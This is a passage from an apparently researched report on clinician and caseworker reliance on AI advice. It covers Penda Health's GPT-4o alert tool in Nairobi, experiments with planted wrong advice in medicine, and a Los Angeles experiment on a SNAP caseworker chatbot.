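Penda Health, a chain of 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried several of these remedies together on a newer kind of alert. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who treat patients on their own after three years of training and a supervised year. In February 2024, Penda gave these officers AI Consult, a tool that used a large language model to comment on a patient's notes when the clinician clicked a button.

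The tool's comments were mostly sound, but clinicians made limited use of them. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The tool's advice on managing patients matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. Some of those notes may have needed no change. In Penda's own figures, clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits.

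Penda therefore rebuilt it to run without a request. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the new version. Whenever a clinician finished typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sent the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returned a colour, a reason and a suggested action. A green tick meant no concerns. A yellow bell marked advice that the clinician could open or ignore. A red pop-up marked a safety-critical problem, and the clinician had to acknowledge it before continuing but could leave the decision unchanged.

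Much of the work went into keeping the red alerts rare and timely. An early version checked the notes when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change it. Early versions also raised red alerts for real gaps in the medical history that nobody at Penda had time to fill, so the developers relaxed the threshold. Because of another fault, dismissing a red alert triggered a new check of half-written notes, which could produce another red alert. The green tick was useful because without it clinicians sat waiting to see whether a warning was coming.

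From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda randomly assigned 57 clinicians at 15 clinics to use the tool and 49 to work without it. The first month was a running-in period. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. The software ran silently for the comparison group, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. Then 108 doctors graded a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit belonged to. The table shows how much lower the error rate was in the group with the tool.

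| Type of error | First month | Main period (from 1 March) |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (could be chance) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (could be chance) | 13% |

During the main period, the tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in one in 14. OpenAI funded the study, and some OpenAI staff are co-authors. The graders agreed only moderately about what counted as an error (kappas of 0.22 to 0.29), although this would tend to obscure a difference between the groups more than create one.

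### How often clinicians left red alerts unresolved

Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of some part of the notes was still red. At the start, the rate was 35% to 40% both for clinicians who could see the red alerts and for those who couldn't. Penda's managers read the alerts, found them generally good, and concluded that too many clinicians were ignoring them.

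They then changed several things at once. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds, after shadowing in the clinics showed that many answers came too late to use. Managers asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit rather than afterward. A respected colleague at each clinic coached the others, and training sessions covered real cases in which a red alert had improved a patient's care. Each clinician also saw how their left-in-red rate compared with their peers', and many were surprised by their own. The rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other.

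No one can say which of these changes mattered most. Some of the early failures happened because red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen at first, not because clinicians were fatigued or chose to ignore them. One infant with low oxygen levels died in that period after the software had raised several red alerts recommending oxygen, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw them. Part of the later improvement came from clinicians making fewer mistakes to begin with, as the share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%. The coaching also did not work for everyone, as the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved improved for a while and then slipped back.

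A target such as the left-in-red rate is only as reliable as the alerts it is based on. The graders found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the treatment check ended red, 54% where it ended yellow and 34% where it ended green. The colours therefore tracked treatment errors to some extent, but a clinician who trusted every green tick would have missed many of them. For the choice of tests, the error rate did not vary with the colour.

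Yellow alerts could also be important. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, recalls a four-month-old with what seemed to be a cold. A yellow alert flagged the baby's raised heart rate, Njeri listened to the heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. If the tool had shown clinicians only red alerts, Njeri would probably have sent the child home.

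A randomised trial of the same tool began four days after the first study ended, this time without added incentives to use it. For *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated 91.8% as safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the experts considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified. These figures are not comparable with the left-in-red rate, which counts visits. Still, they suggest that being accurate and fairly rare is not enough to make people act on alerts, and that the coaching at Penda had helped.

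The trial found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes but no clear benefit to patients. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with no effect. Michigan Public quotes a co-author's estimate that a trial would need about 139,000 people to determine whether the tool benefits patients.

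### The time it takes to check

Even good advice takes time to read. In the first Penda study, the group with the tool received about 155,000 responses, between seven and eight per visit, though many were green ticks that needed no reply. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Penda handles more than 1,000 visits a day, so the same gap on every visit would take up about 57 hours of clinicians' time daily. The model cost about four US cents per patient in the later trial, so staff time is by far the larger expense.

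Some of the extra time was evidently well spent. The gap between the groups widened as the number of checks in a visit rose, and in those longer visits clinicians with the tool also made fewer treatment errors than those without it. Clinicians also spent some of the time writing longer notes, partly because the model had access only to what they typed. One complained of getting a red alert about injections even after documenting that the patient could not keep any medicine down.

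The extra time largely disappeared in the randomised trial, where the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups. Faster software may explain this, or clinicians may have spent less time on the advice once nobody was coaching them to act on it. Njeri, who may see five or six patients an hour, finds about half the recommendations helpful and the rest less helpful but seldom wrong. This is an excellent record compared with hospital alerts, but a clinician still has to read each recommendation to find out whether it is helpful.

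## How clinicians respond when the advice is wrong

Most override studies examine only the alerts that doctors dismissed, so they give little idea of how often clinicians follow bad advice. Researchers can measure this in an experiment by deliberately making some of the advice wrong.

### Two early prescribing experiments

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list of drugs included one that was dangerous for that patient. For three patients, the software raised an alert about the dangerous drug. For three others, it missed the dangerous drug and raised a false alert about a safe one. For the remaining three, the students knew that the software was not checking any drugs.

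| | Missed the dangerous drug | Withheld the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts were very effective, but students made more errors with wrong alerts than with no alerts. Their errors were of omission, missing a problem because the software had not flagged it, and of commission, acting on a false warning. The rise in omissions is a little hard to interpret, because every patient with a missing alert also had a false one. A student who had just removed a safe drug may have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking.

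The students had the means to catch these mistakes. Each alert linked to a standard drug reference, and the researchers had told students to trust the reference if it differed from the alert. They had also described the alerts as "highly accurate" but occasionally wrong, although half were false. Some students overrode a false alert because they checked the reference and found no interaction listed. Others overrode correct alerts for reasons such as "patient usual dose", which could also appear in a hospital log. The students were novices with no real patient to harm, and Lyell and colleagues caution that the percentages are not estimates for working doctors.

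In a doctoral thesis, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, Goddard (2012) asked 26 British general practitioners (GPs) to each write prescriptions for 20 fictional cases. The GPs then saw computer advice, which was wrong in 30% of cases, and could change their answers. They changed 68 answers from wrong to right and 27 from right to wrong, raising accuracy from 50.4% to 58.3%.

Despite this net gain, the GPs were poor at telling good advice from bad. Since the simulator assigned the wrong advice at random, about half of the 156 cases with wrong advice should have started with a right answer. The GPs therefore abandoned roughly 34% of the right answers that the advice contradicted. By the same reasoning, they corrected roughly 38% of their wrong answers when the advice was right. The two rates are almost the same, so accuracy rose mainly because most of the advice was right.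 Goddard reached a similar conclusion after finding that 72% of the changes that affected whether an answer was correct were improvements, which is about what one would expect if GPs had changed their answers regardless of the quality of the advice.

Distrusting the simulator did not protect GPs much either. Four said afterwards that they had found it unreliable, but all four had changed some answers, and two had changed a right answer to a wrong one. The sample was small and possibly unusual, as only 23 people joined after an email went to 3,005 GPs.

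### Planted errors in AI diagnoses

Researchers have since repeated this kind of test with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got sound recommendations for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three cases. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations.

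Physicians given sound recommendations made the right main diagnosis 90.5% of the time, against 76.1% for a second group given some wrong ones. This difference understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group also had sound recommendations on three cases. If both groups did equally well on those three, the second group was right on only about 62% of the rest.

The course didn't make the physicians immune to automation bias. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Lyell and colleagues report that training about the bias, prompts to check the advice and practice with a system that fails have all had little success in reducing it.

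Clinical experience may help clinicians resist wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in Ankara in which 20 radiology residents were given written reports of 15 fictional breast scans. Each report included an AI estimate of cancer risk, and about half the estimates were deliberately wrong. The ten junior residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, far less often when the estimate was wrong. For cancers the AI had called low-risk, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Wrong estimates hardly affected the ten senior residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast radiology.

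The senior residents seem to have recognised the errors. Asked to rate their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5, they gave a median of 5 to the right estimates and 1 to the wrong ones, whereas the juniors gave 4 and 3. This is the best example of doctors resisting wrong advice, though it is based on ten people. The errors were probably also easy to spot, since the wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points and the residents read descriptions of the scans, not the images.

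Senior doctors did much worse when they read real mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table compares the results with those of the two newer studies.

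| Participants | Share of advice that was wrong | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians in Pakistan | Half | 90.5% | About 62% (estimate) |
| Junior residents, Ankara | About half | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Senior residents, Ankara | About half | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Inexperienced mammogram readers | 24% | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced readers | 24% | 81.3% | 24.8% |
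| Very experienced readers | 24% | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helps, but how much seems to depend on whether people can verify the advice using the information they have. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, also found that experts and more self-confident users were less likely to follow incorrect advice. In Goddard's study, GPs with more years in practice changed fewer answers, but they were no more accurate.

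Neither of the newer studies had a group working without advice, so they cannot show whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulation in which 223 healthcare professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than they were alone.

### Mistakes doctors would have made anyway

A doctor who agrees with wrong advice may have reached the same wrong answer without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured how much of the agreement is coincidence. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The researchers randomly assigned each consultation either to have an AI assistant listen and show its suggested diagnoses on the screen, or to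 have it produce suggestions that the doctor never saw.

When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong and visible, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time, after adjustment for differences between doctors and cases. When the suggestion was wrong and hidden, the two still matched 38.8% of the time. Most of the apparent over-reliance was therefore a shared mistake, presumably because a misleading case misleads doctors and models alike. The remaining gap of 17 percentage points could be due to chance. The assistant also did some good: with it, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. (The authors' affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.)

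Planted errors are less prone to this problem, because a doctor working alone would seldom make the same mistake. But they may be easier to spot than a model's own errors, so neither kind of experiment gives an unbiased estimate of what happens in practice.

### Explanations and sources

An obvious remedy is to have the model show its reasoning. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave each radiologist 20 real cases. One group worked alone. The second saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, the third saw the diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, and the fourth saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each. The researchers left the model's own mistakes in place and added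 none.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those working alone. The other two formats brought smaller gains that could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's errors, but their figures only partly support this. When the model was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with a bare answer, so the reasoning made them no better at rejecting wrong answers.

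The list performed very badly. When its first item was wrong, radiologists' answers still matched it in 63% to 80% of cases. The researchers suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so people stop considering anything else. This explanation is plausible, and it points to a problem, because a list of alternatives looks like the more cautious way to present uncertain advice.

Some of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning also arose because the model was more accurate in that format. It was right in 80% of cases, against 75% with a bare answer and 65% for the first item on the list. The reasoning format still did better in an analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness. There was no significant benefit in a comparison limited to cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, though this left out many of the cases in which the format could have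 mattered.

Sources can also mislead clinicians. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions. They then saw a language model's answers with links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports, judged whether these sources supported the answers, and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

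These physicians were better than Goddard's GPs at telling good advice from bad. When they were wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer 64% of the time. When they were right and the model was wrong, they gave up their answer 35% of the time. They rarely did so if they thought that none of the sources supported the model's wrong answer, keeping their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who saw support in at least one source kept their right answer in only 8 of 23.

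The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the sources themselves after seeing the answer. Those who already found the answer convincing may have rated its sources more generously, so the ratings could be a result of persuasion as well as a cause. Still, a citation is supposed to make an answer easier to check, and many physicians in this study checked it and became more confident in a wrong answer.

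### Why doctors dismiss alerts but follow wrong diagnoses

These results seem hard to reconcile with the evidence from hospitals. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu, 2026) reports override rates consistently above 90% for drug interaction alerts, yet Lyell's students followed nearly two thirds of false alerts.

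Doctors in experiments also reject correct advice, which explains part of the contradiction. Chanda's physicians ignored the model in 36% of the cases where it would have corrected them, and Goddard's GPs did so in about 62%. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of people examining the gullet for signs of disease, examiners reached a wrong diagnosis after disregarding a correct AI suggestion in 16% of cases. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, cites a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. Doctors rely both too little and too much on the same tools, but this does not explain why they mostly dismiss advice in hospitals and accept it much more often in experiments.

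The most likely reason for a gap this large is that users had learned to expect different things. A hospital doctor has seen thousands of alerts, most of them worthless. Participants in these experiments had usually first used the tool that day, often with some reason to think it was good. Lyell's students had heard that the alerts were highly accurate, and only seven of the 120 had any training in electronic prescribing. Dratsch's radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. Research outside medicine, which Lyell and colleagues cite, also suggests that people become worse at noticing an automated system's failures as it becomes more reliable.

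However, people do not seem to learn a tool's precision accurately. In the experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians decided whether to give a treatment, saw how patients fared, and struggled to learn from outcomes that contradicted the AI. Observing themselves may not help much either. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, those whose accuracy improved with AI and those whose accuracy got worse both rated it as more influential than did students whose accuracy did not change. Doctors may also learn lessons that are too general. At Brigham and Women's Hospital, they wrongly overrode most of the older, well-targeted kidney alerts in intensive care, as if they had learned that alerts are a nuisance but not which ones are good. None of the experiments gave different groups tools with different track records, so the evidence for this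 explanation is circumstantial.

Another difference is that a drug alert arrives after the doctor has chosen a drug, whereas diagnostic advice often arrives before the doctor has settled on a diagnosis. But having an answer already does not seem to make people resistant to advice, since clinicians who answered first often switched. Goddard's GPs and Chanda's physicians gave up about a third of the right answers that the advice contradicted. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians who had made their own diagnosis adopted the AI's answer 79.2% of the time when it disagreed, which was usually wise because the AI was very accurate. Lyell's false alerts also appeared after the student had entered the prescription, as in a hospital.

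Findings on when to give clinicians advice are mixed. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions helped much more if they came before doctors formed a first hypothesis. But *AI Consilium* reports that AI improved diagnosis as both a first and a second opinion in Everett, Bunning and colleagues' randomised trial with 70 clinicians.

Whether clinicians follow advice seems to depend more on the grounds for their own answer than on whether they have one. GPs were less confident in the answers they later changed than in those they kept. Among the ear specialists, professors adopted the AI's diagnosis in 65.8% of disagreements, compared with about 80% or more for residents. Lyell's students worked from somebody else's list and knew the patient only from a short description, whereas a hospital doctor renewing a prescription often knows that the patient tolerates the drug. Doctors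 at Sanford Health overrode the genetic alerts far more often when the patient had a recent prescription, which fits this pattern.

The effort required has the same effect. Dismissing a hospital alert can take one click, while following it means finding another drug and perhaps explaining the change to the patient. In Lyell's experiment, a student could follow an alert by leaving the drug out, but had to give a reason for overriding it. A wrong diagnosis from a chatbot is also easier to adopt than to disprove, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when advice is harder to check.

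This explanation has the best causal evidence, because the near hard stop in the Philadelphia trial greatly raised compliance, largely by making an override more laborious. It can't be the whole story, though. Lyell's students over-relied on the alerts just as much with three drugs to check as with eight, and interruptions made no difference. (The longer lists produced hardly more errors in the cases without alerts, so they may not have been much harder.)

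The Penda clinics are a useful test because the three influences conflicted there. The red alerts were usually right, which should have encouraged clinicians to follow them. But the alerts arrived after a clinician had typed a plan, and acknowledging one took less work than changing the plan. In the later trial, clinicians acted at least partly on most red alerts. Hospital doctors act on far fewer of their drug alerts, but the Penda response was still well below what the quality of the advice justified.

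## The Los Angeles experiment with food-assistance caseworkers

Gosciak and colleagues gave nonprofit caseworkers the kind of test that researchers have given doctors. They showed the caseworkers chatbot suggestions about SNAP that were deliberately right or wrong, to measure under-reliance and over-reliance in the same group. The experiment is the most direct evidence on how caseworkers respond to AI advice about eligibility.

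The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers between May and July 2025 from nonprofits that do outreach in Los Angeles. The caseworkers averaged about four years of experience, and 79% said they knew CalFresh, California's version of SNAP, at least moderately well. The researchers randomly assigned 31 of them to answer questions alone and 94 to answer with a suggestion beside every question. They asked everyone not to look anything up.

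### How the researchers made the questions and the advice

Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions, each with four or five options and one correct answer. To make the questions realistic but difficult, the researchers used federal audit data on SNAP cases from 2017 to 2022 to identify the mistakes agencies made most often, such as disregarding income the client had reported. They then had GPT-4 write questions about those mistakes. Experts who had audited SNAP cases for two states revised the questions, and at least two of them confirmed each answer. This produced 770 questions, and the experiment used 89 of them, spread over four overlapping tests.

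A panel beside each question listed the client's age, gender, citizenship, disability status and type of employment. These details made no difference to the answer in most questions, but in four of the 45 a detail could reverse it, as in the example of the client claiming the cost of a medical trip. Changing the client's age or gender did not affect how well caseworkers did.

The suggestions came from GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. The researchers ran both models many times with the instructions of a real chatbot for Los Angeles caseworkers, built by the public-services software company Nava. They collected wrong answers that the models gave without being told to. For each question, SNAP experts and the researchers chose the most helpful correct suggestion and, if there was one, the most plausible wrong suggestion. Only 35 of the 89 questions had a wrong suggestion. These mistakes are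 more realistic than planted errors, though caseworkers saw the most plausible ones rather than typical ones.

The researchers varied how many wrong suggestions each caseworker saw, from none to 21 out of 45, so the simulated chatbot was between 53% and 100% accurate. The suggestions appeared gradually on the screen, as if a chatbot were typing them.

### How much the advice helped

| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers | Average accuracy of the advice | Caseworkers' accuracy |
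|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 31 | – | 49.0% |
| Low (53–73%) | 26 | 63% | 57.1% |
| Medium (80–93%) | 17 | 87% | 73.2% |
| High (96–100%) | 51 | 98% | 76.3% |

Even the low-quality advice raised scores by eight percentage points, and the high-quality advice raised them by 27. The unaided score was 49%, compared with the 20% to 25% that guessing would have produced. The questions were hard because they were based on errors made by government eligibility workers, who have more training in SNAP and fewer other programmes to master. The caseworkers thought only about half of the questions resembled situations they met in their daily work.

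Some of the gain probably came from the people without advice getting tired. In the researchers' fitted trends, the unaided group got steadily worse as the test went on while the group with advice improved slightly, so the benefit of advice grew from about 13 percentage points at the first question to about 30 at the last. A caseworker who looks up a single question between appointments might gain less than the average of 21 points.

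Halfway through the test, an attention check told participants to select a particular option they would not otherwise have chosen, and 37% failed to do so. Gosciak and colleagues kept these people in the main results because caseworkers are often distracted on the job too. Excluding them changes the results little. The remaining caseworkers scored 50.4% without advice and 76.6% with high-quality advice.

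### The advice that caseworkers did not use

Caseworkers did worse than the chatbot at every level of chatbot quality, and the gap widened from about six percentage points with low-quality advice to about 22 with high-quality advice. The researchers call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and consider it a much larger problem than over-reliance, given how accurate chatbots are likely to become.

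The gap was largest on hard questions. Caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions still answered just 65% of the hard questions correctly, compared with 22% for those working alone. They rejected about a third of the correct answers on questions where they would have done no better than guessing without help.

Caseworkers clearly fell short of the advice, but the evidence that their accuracy stopped rising is weak. Only 17 people saw medium-quality advice, so the small difference between 73.2% and 76.3% is very uncertain. The researchers also fitted a straight line, which matches the individual scores slightly better than the three quality bands do. On this line, each extra percentage point of chatbot accuracy adds about 0.57 points to caseworkers' accuracy, and a perfect chatbot would bring them to about 78%. If the line is right, improving the chatbot is worthwhile however accurate it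 already is.

The gap can widen without caseworkers becoming more suspicious of better tools. Across all the questions, they answered wrongly about a fifth of the time when the suggestion was right. If that share stays the same, a more accurate tool gives them more right suggestions to reject. With a poor tool, they make up for part of the loss by using their own knowledge to catch some of its mistakes.

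Gosciak and colleagues suspect that the cause is a lack of trust. This explanation seems incomplete, since about three quarters of the caseworkers who saw suggestions rated them very or extremely helpful. Some may have trusted the chatbot in general but rejected its suggestions when they contradicted a rule the caseworkers thought they knew. Others were probably not reading carefully.

### When a wrong suggestion costs more than a right one gains

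To separate the effects of right and wrong advice, the researchers compared answers to the 35 questions that had both kinds of advice. They sorted these questions by how well the unaided group had answered them.

| Questions | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
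| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

The last column, which is calculated from the other three, gives the share of suggestions that must be right for caseworkers to do as well with the tool as without it:

break-even accuracy = (no advice − wrong advice) ÷ (right advice − wrong advice)

On easy questions, suggestions must be right (75.0 − 29.7) ÷ (85.4 − 29.7), or 81%, of the time to break even. A right suggestion raises accuracy by only about 10 percentage points, because most caseworkers already knew the answer, while a wrong one lowers it by 45. More than four right suggestions are needed to make up for one wrong one. On hard questions the figures are almost exactly reversed, and one right suggestion makes up for nearly five wrong ones.

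The 17% for hard questions is lower than a chatbot would score by picking options at random. It is this low because unaided caseworkers scored at about the level of chance on those questions, so there were few correct answers for wrong advice to change. An office where nobody knows the answer to a difficult case should still ask someone who does, rather than rely on a very inaccurate tool.

All these thresholds are rough, and the one for easy questions is based on four questions. In the researchers' main analysis of the 35 questions, the gain from correct advice on easy questions could be due to chance. If the true gain were zero, any tool that ever made a mistake on easy questions would do harm on them. The threshold is about 86% for the caseworkers who passed the attention check, and about 90% in an analysis of all 89 questions.

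The sorting also introduces a bias. Each question had only about 16 answers from the unaided group, and some questions probably count as easy because those few people happened to do well on them. This makes wrong advice look more harmful on easy questions than it is, and right advice look more useful on hard ones. The true thresholds are probably closer together than 81% and 17%.

The calculation also assumes that a suggestion has the same effect regardless of how accurate the tool's other suggestions are. That assumption held reasonably well over 45 questions but might not over months of use.

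Even so, the general pattern is plausible, and it implies that the better people are at a task, the more accurate a tool must be before it helps them. Eligibility workers specialise in SNAP, so they would find more of these questions easy, and a chatbot that helps nonprofit staff could make government staff perform worse. But eligibility workers might also be better at spotting the chatbot's mistakes, in which case it could help them at a lower accuracy. The experiment included no eligibility workers, so it cannot show whether a chatbot would help them.

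A real chatbot's mistakes may also fall mostly on questions where they do less damage. The researchers divided the 89 questions by difficulty into three groups of about 30. Only four of the easy questions had a wrong suggestion, compared with 20 of the hard ones. The researchers left out some wrong suggestions to keep the tests balanced, so these counts don't cleanly measure the models' error rates. Still, the pattern suggests that models tend to fail on the same questions as people. If so, a tool that is 80% accurate overall could be well above 81% accurate on the easy questions.

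The results are more worrying for questions whose answers depended on a fact about the client. Caseworkers answered 33% of these correctly without a suggestion, 68% with a correct suggestion, and only 7% with a wrong one. A suggestion that applies the rule for working-age adults to a pensioner can look entirely sound, and a caseworker has to know that age matters to notice the mistake.

Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot for the most consequential questions, such as those about eligibility. Their results count against a general ban, because correct advice from the chatbot helped most on the hard questions. A ban would make sense if staff then checked the policy manual or asked a specialist, but in the experiment, caseworkers without the chatbot relied on memory.

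### Caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one

After the test, caseworkers estimated what share of the suggestions had been correct. Their estimates were almost unrelated to the chatbot's actual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. The median estimate was 80%.

Caseworkers reported using about 70% of the suggestions, and how often they agreed did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. Agreement depended more on the caseworker. Those who had agreed with more of the earlier suggestions were more likely to agree with the next one, whatever the chatbot's quality.

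These caseworkers resemble office B, the imaginary office at the start whose staff followed right and wrong advice equally often. The unaided scores show how caseworkers would have answered on their own, so they can be used to estimate how often the advice changed answers. If right advice never changed a right answer to a wrong one, and wrong advice never did the reverse, then right suggestions corrected about 56% of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong, and wrong suggestions spoiled about 51% of those that would have been right.

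The two rates were also nearly equal for Goddard's GPs, at a little over a third. The caseworkers' rates may be higher because they saw the suggestion before committing to an answer.

Caseworkers who believed the chatbot was accurate scored higher, even after allowing for its actual accuracy. Their higher scores reflected the quality of the chatbots rather than their own good judgment. Even the worst chatbot was about as accurate as an unaided caseworker, so following any of them more often tended to raise a person's score. Trusting the chatbot would have been a poor strategy on the easy questions, or for anyone who knew the rules well.

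To the researchers' surprise, caseworkers did not trust the chatbot less as it made more mistakes, or give up on it after too many, even when 21 of its 45 suggestions were wrong. The researchers had assumed both would happen when they simulated the experiment to decide how many people to recruit. Hospital doctors do seem to learn to dismiss bad alerts, but they see thousands of them, and a useless alert is often obvious. A wrong answer about a deduction looks much like a right one, and these caseworkers had only their own knowledge to judge it by.

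### Would citations help?

The suggestions in the experiment had no citations. Gosciak and colleagues propose adding word-for-word quotations from policy documents so that caseworkers can check the advice against its source. In follow-up work, they are studying whether the quotations make caseworkers more accurate.

Experiments in another field are moderately encouraging. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations on a chatbot that makes statements about data. People rated wrong statements as less accurate when they came with citations than with no explanation, and tended to rate correct statements as more accurate. But people also tended to see the chatbot as less reliable overall when it gave citations, possibly because its mistakes were easier to notice. Caseworkers who reacted this way might reject even more of the correct advice.

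The participants rated statements and made no decisions about clients. The dermatology physicians described earlier also had links to sources, and those who thought a source supported a wrong answer usually adopted that answer. Citations also help only if people read them. The caseworkers in Los Angeles spent a median of 37 seconds on a question with advice and 38 seconds without it, which would leave little time to consult a policy manual.

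Other remedies also have problems. Gosciak and colleagues cite research in which warnings about a tool's limitations helped little, and they caution that warnings could also reduce trust in accurate advice. Showing the model's confidence can raise trust without raising accuracy if people and models make mistakes on the same questions, as they seem to here.

### How accurate real chatbots are

Nava's real chatbot correctly answered 85% of the experiment's 89 multiple-choice questions. On the sets of 45 that caseworkers received, it would have scored between 76% and 82%. When the researchers asked the same 89 questions without answer options, its score fell to 76%, in many cases because it focused on minor details and didn't answer the question. The open-ended score is more realistic because caseworkers ask open questions.

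Newer models are better, but it is unclear by how much. The top score in Vals AI's tests of SNAP questions rose by nearly nine percentage points between June and October 2026, when Claude Opus 5 led the ranking. These scores cannot be compared directly with Nava's 85% because each question has about seven criteria, and a reply can lose marks for leaving out a deadline even if it is right about eligibility. The scores may also be slightly too low. In a check of about 120 criteria, the AI grader failed 15 that the experts had passed and passed seven that they had failed.

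An agency can learn more from what improved the models' performance. When a model had to reply at once, without searching the web, it met 28% of the criteria on average. Adding web search raised this to 33%, while letting the model ask the client follow-up questions raised it to 53%. Most of the difficulty is evidently in finding out the relevant facts about the client.

Participants in the Los Angeles experiment did not have to write a query, because the client's details and a ready-made suggestion were already on the screen. Experts had also chosen the clearest correct suggestions they could find. A caseworker using a real chatbot has to know which facts to type in, and one who leaves out the client's disability may get an answer that fits the facts entered but is wrong for the client. The gains in the experiment are therefore probably close to the most that a chatbot of a given accuracy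 could deliver.

### Fourteen weeks in real offices

Nava also tested its chatbot with caseworkers who were helping real clients. Route Fifty's *Los Angeles turns to AI to give public benefits enrollment a boost* (2025) covered the launch with Imagine LA, a nonprofit that works to reduce homelessness and poverty. The chatbot was part of Benefit Navigator, an online tool that helps caseworkers find benefits and tax credits for their clients. The chatbot drew only on sources Nava had approved and linked to them in its answers.

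*Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports the results of a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations. About 65% of them used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week. Use declined over time. It was higher at sites that took in new clients quickly than at those that worked with the same people for a long time, and it depended on whether managers and colleagues encouraged it.

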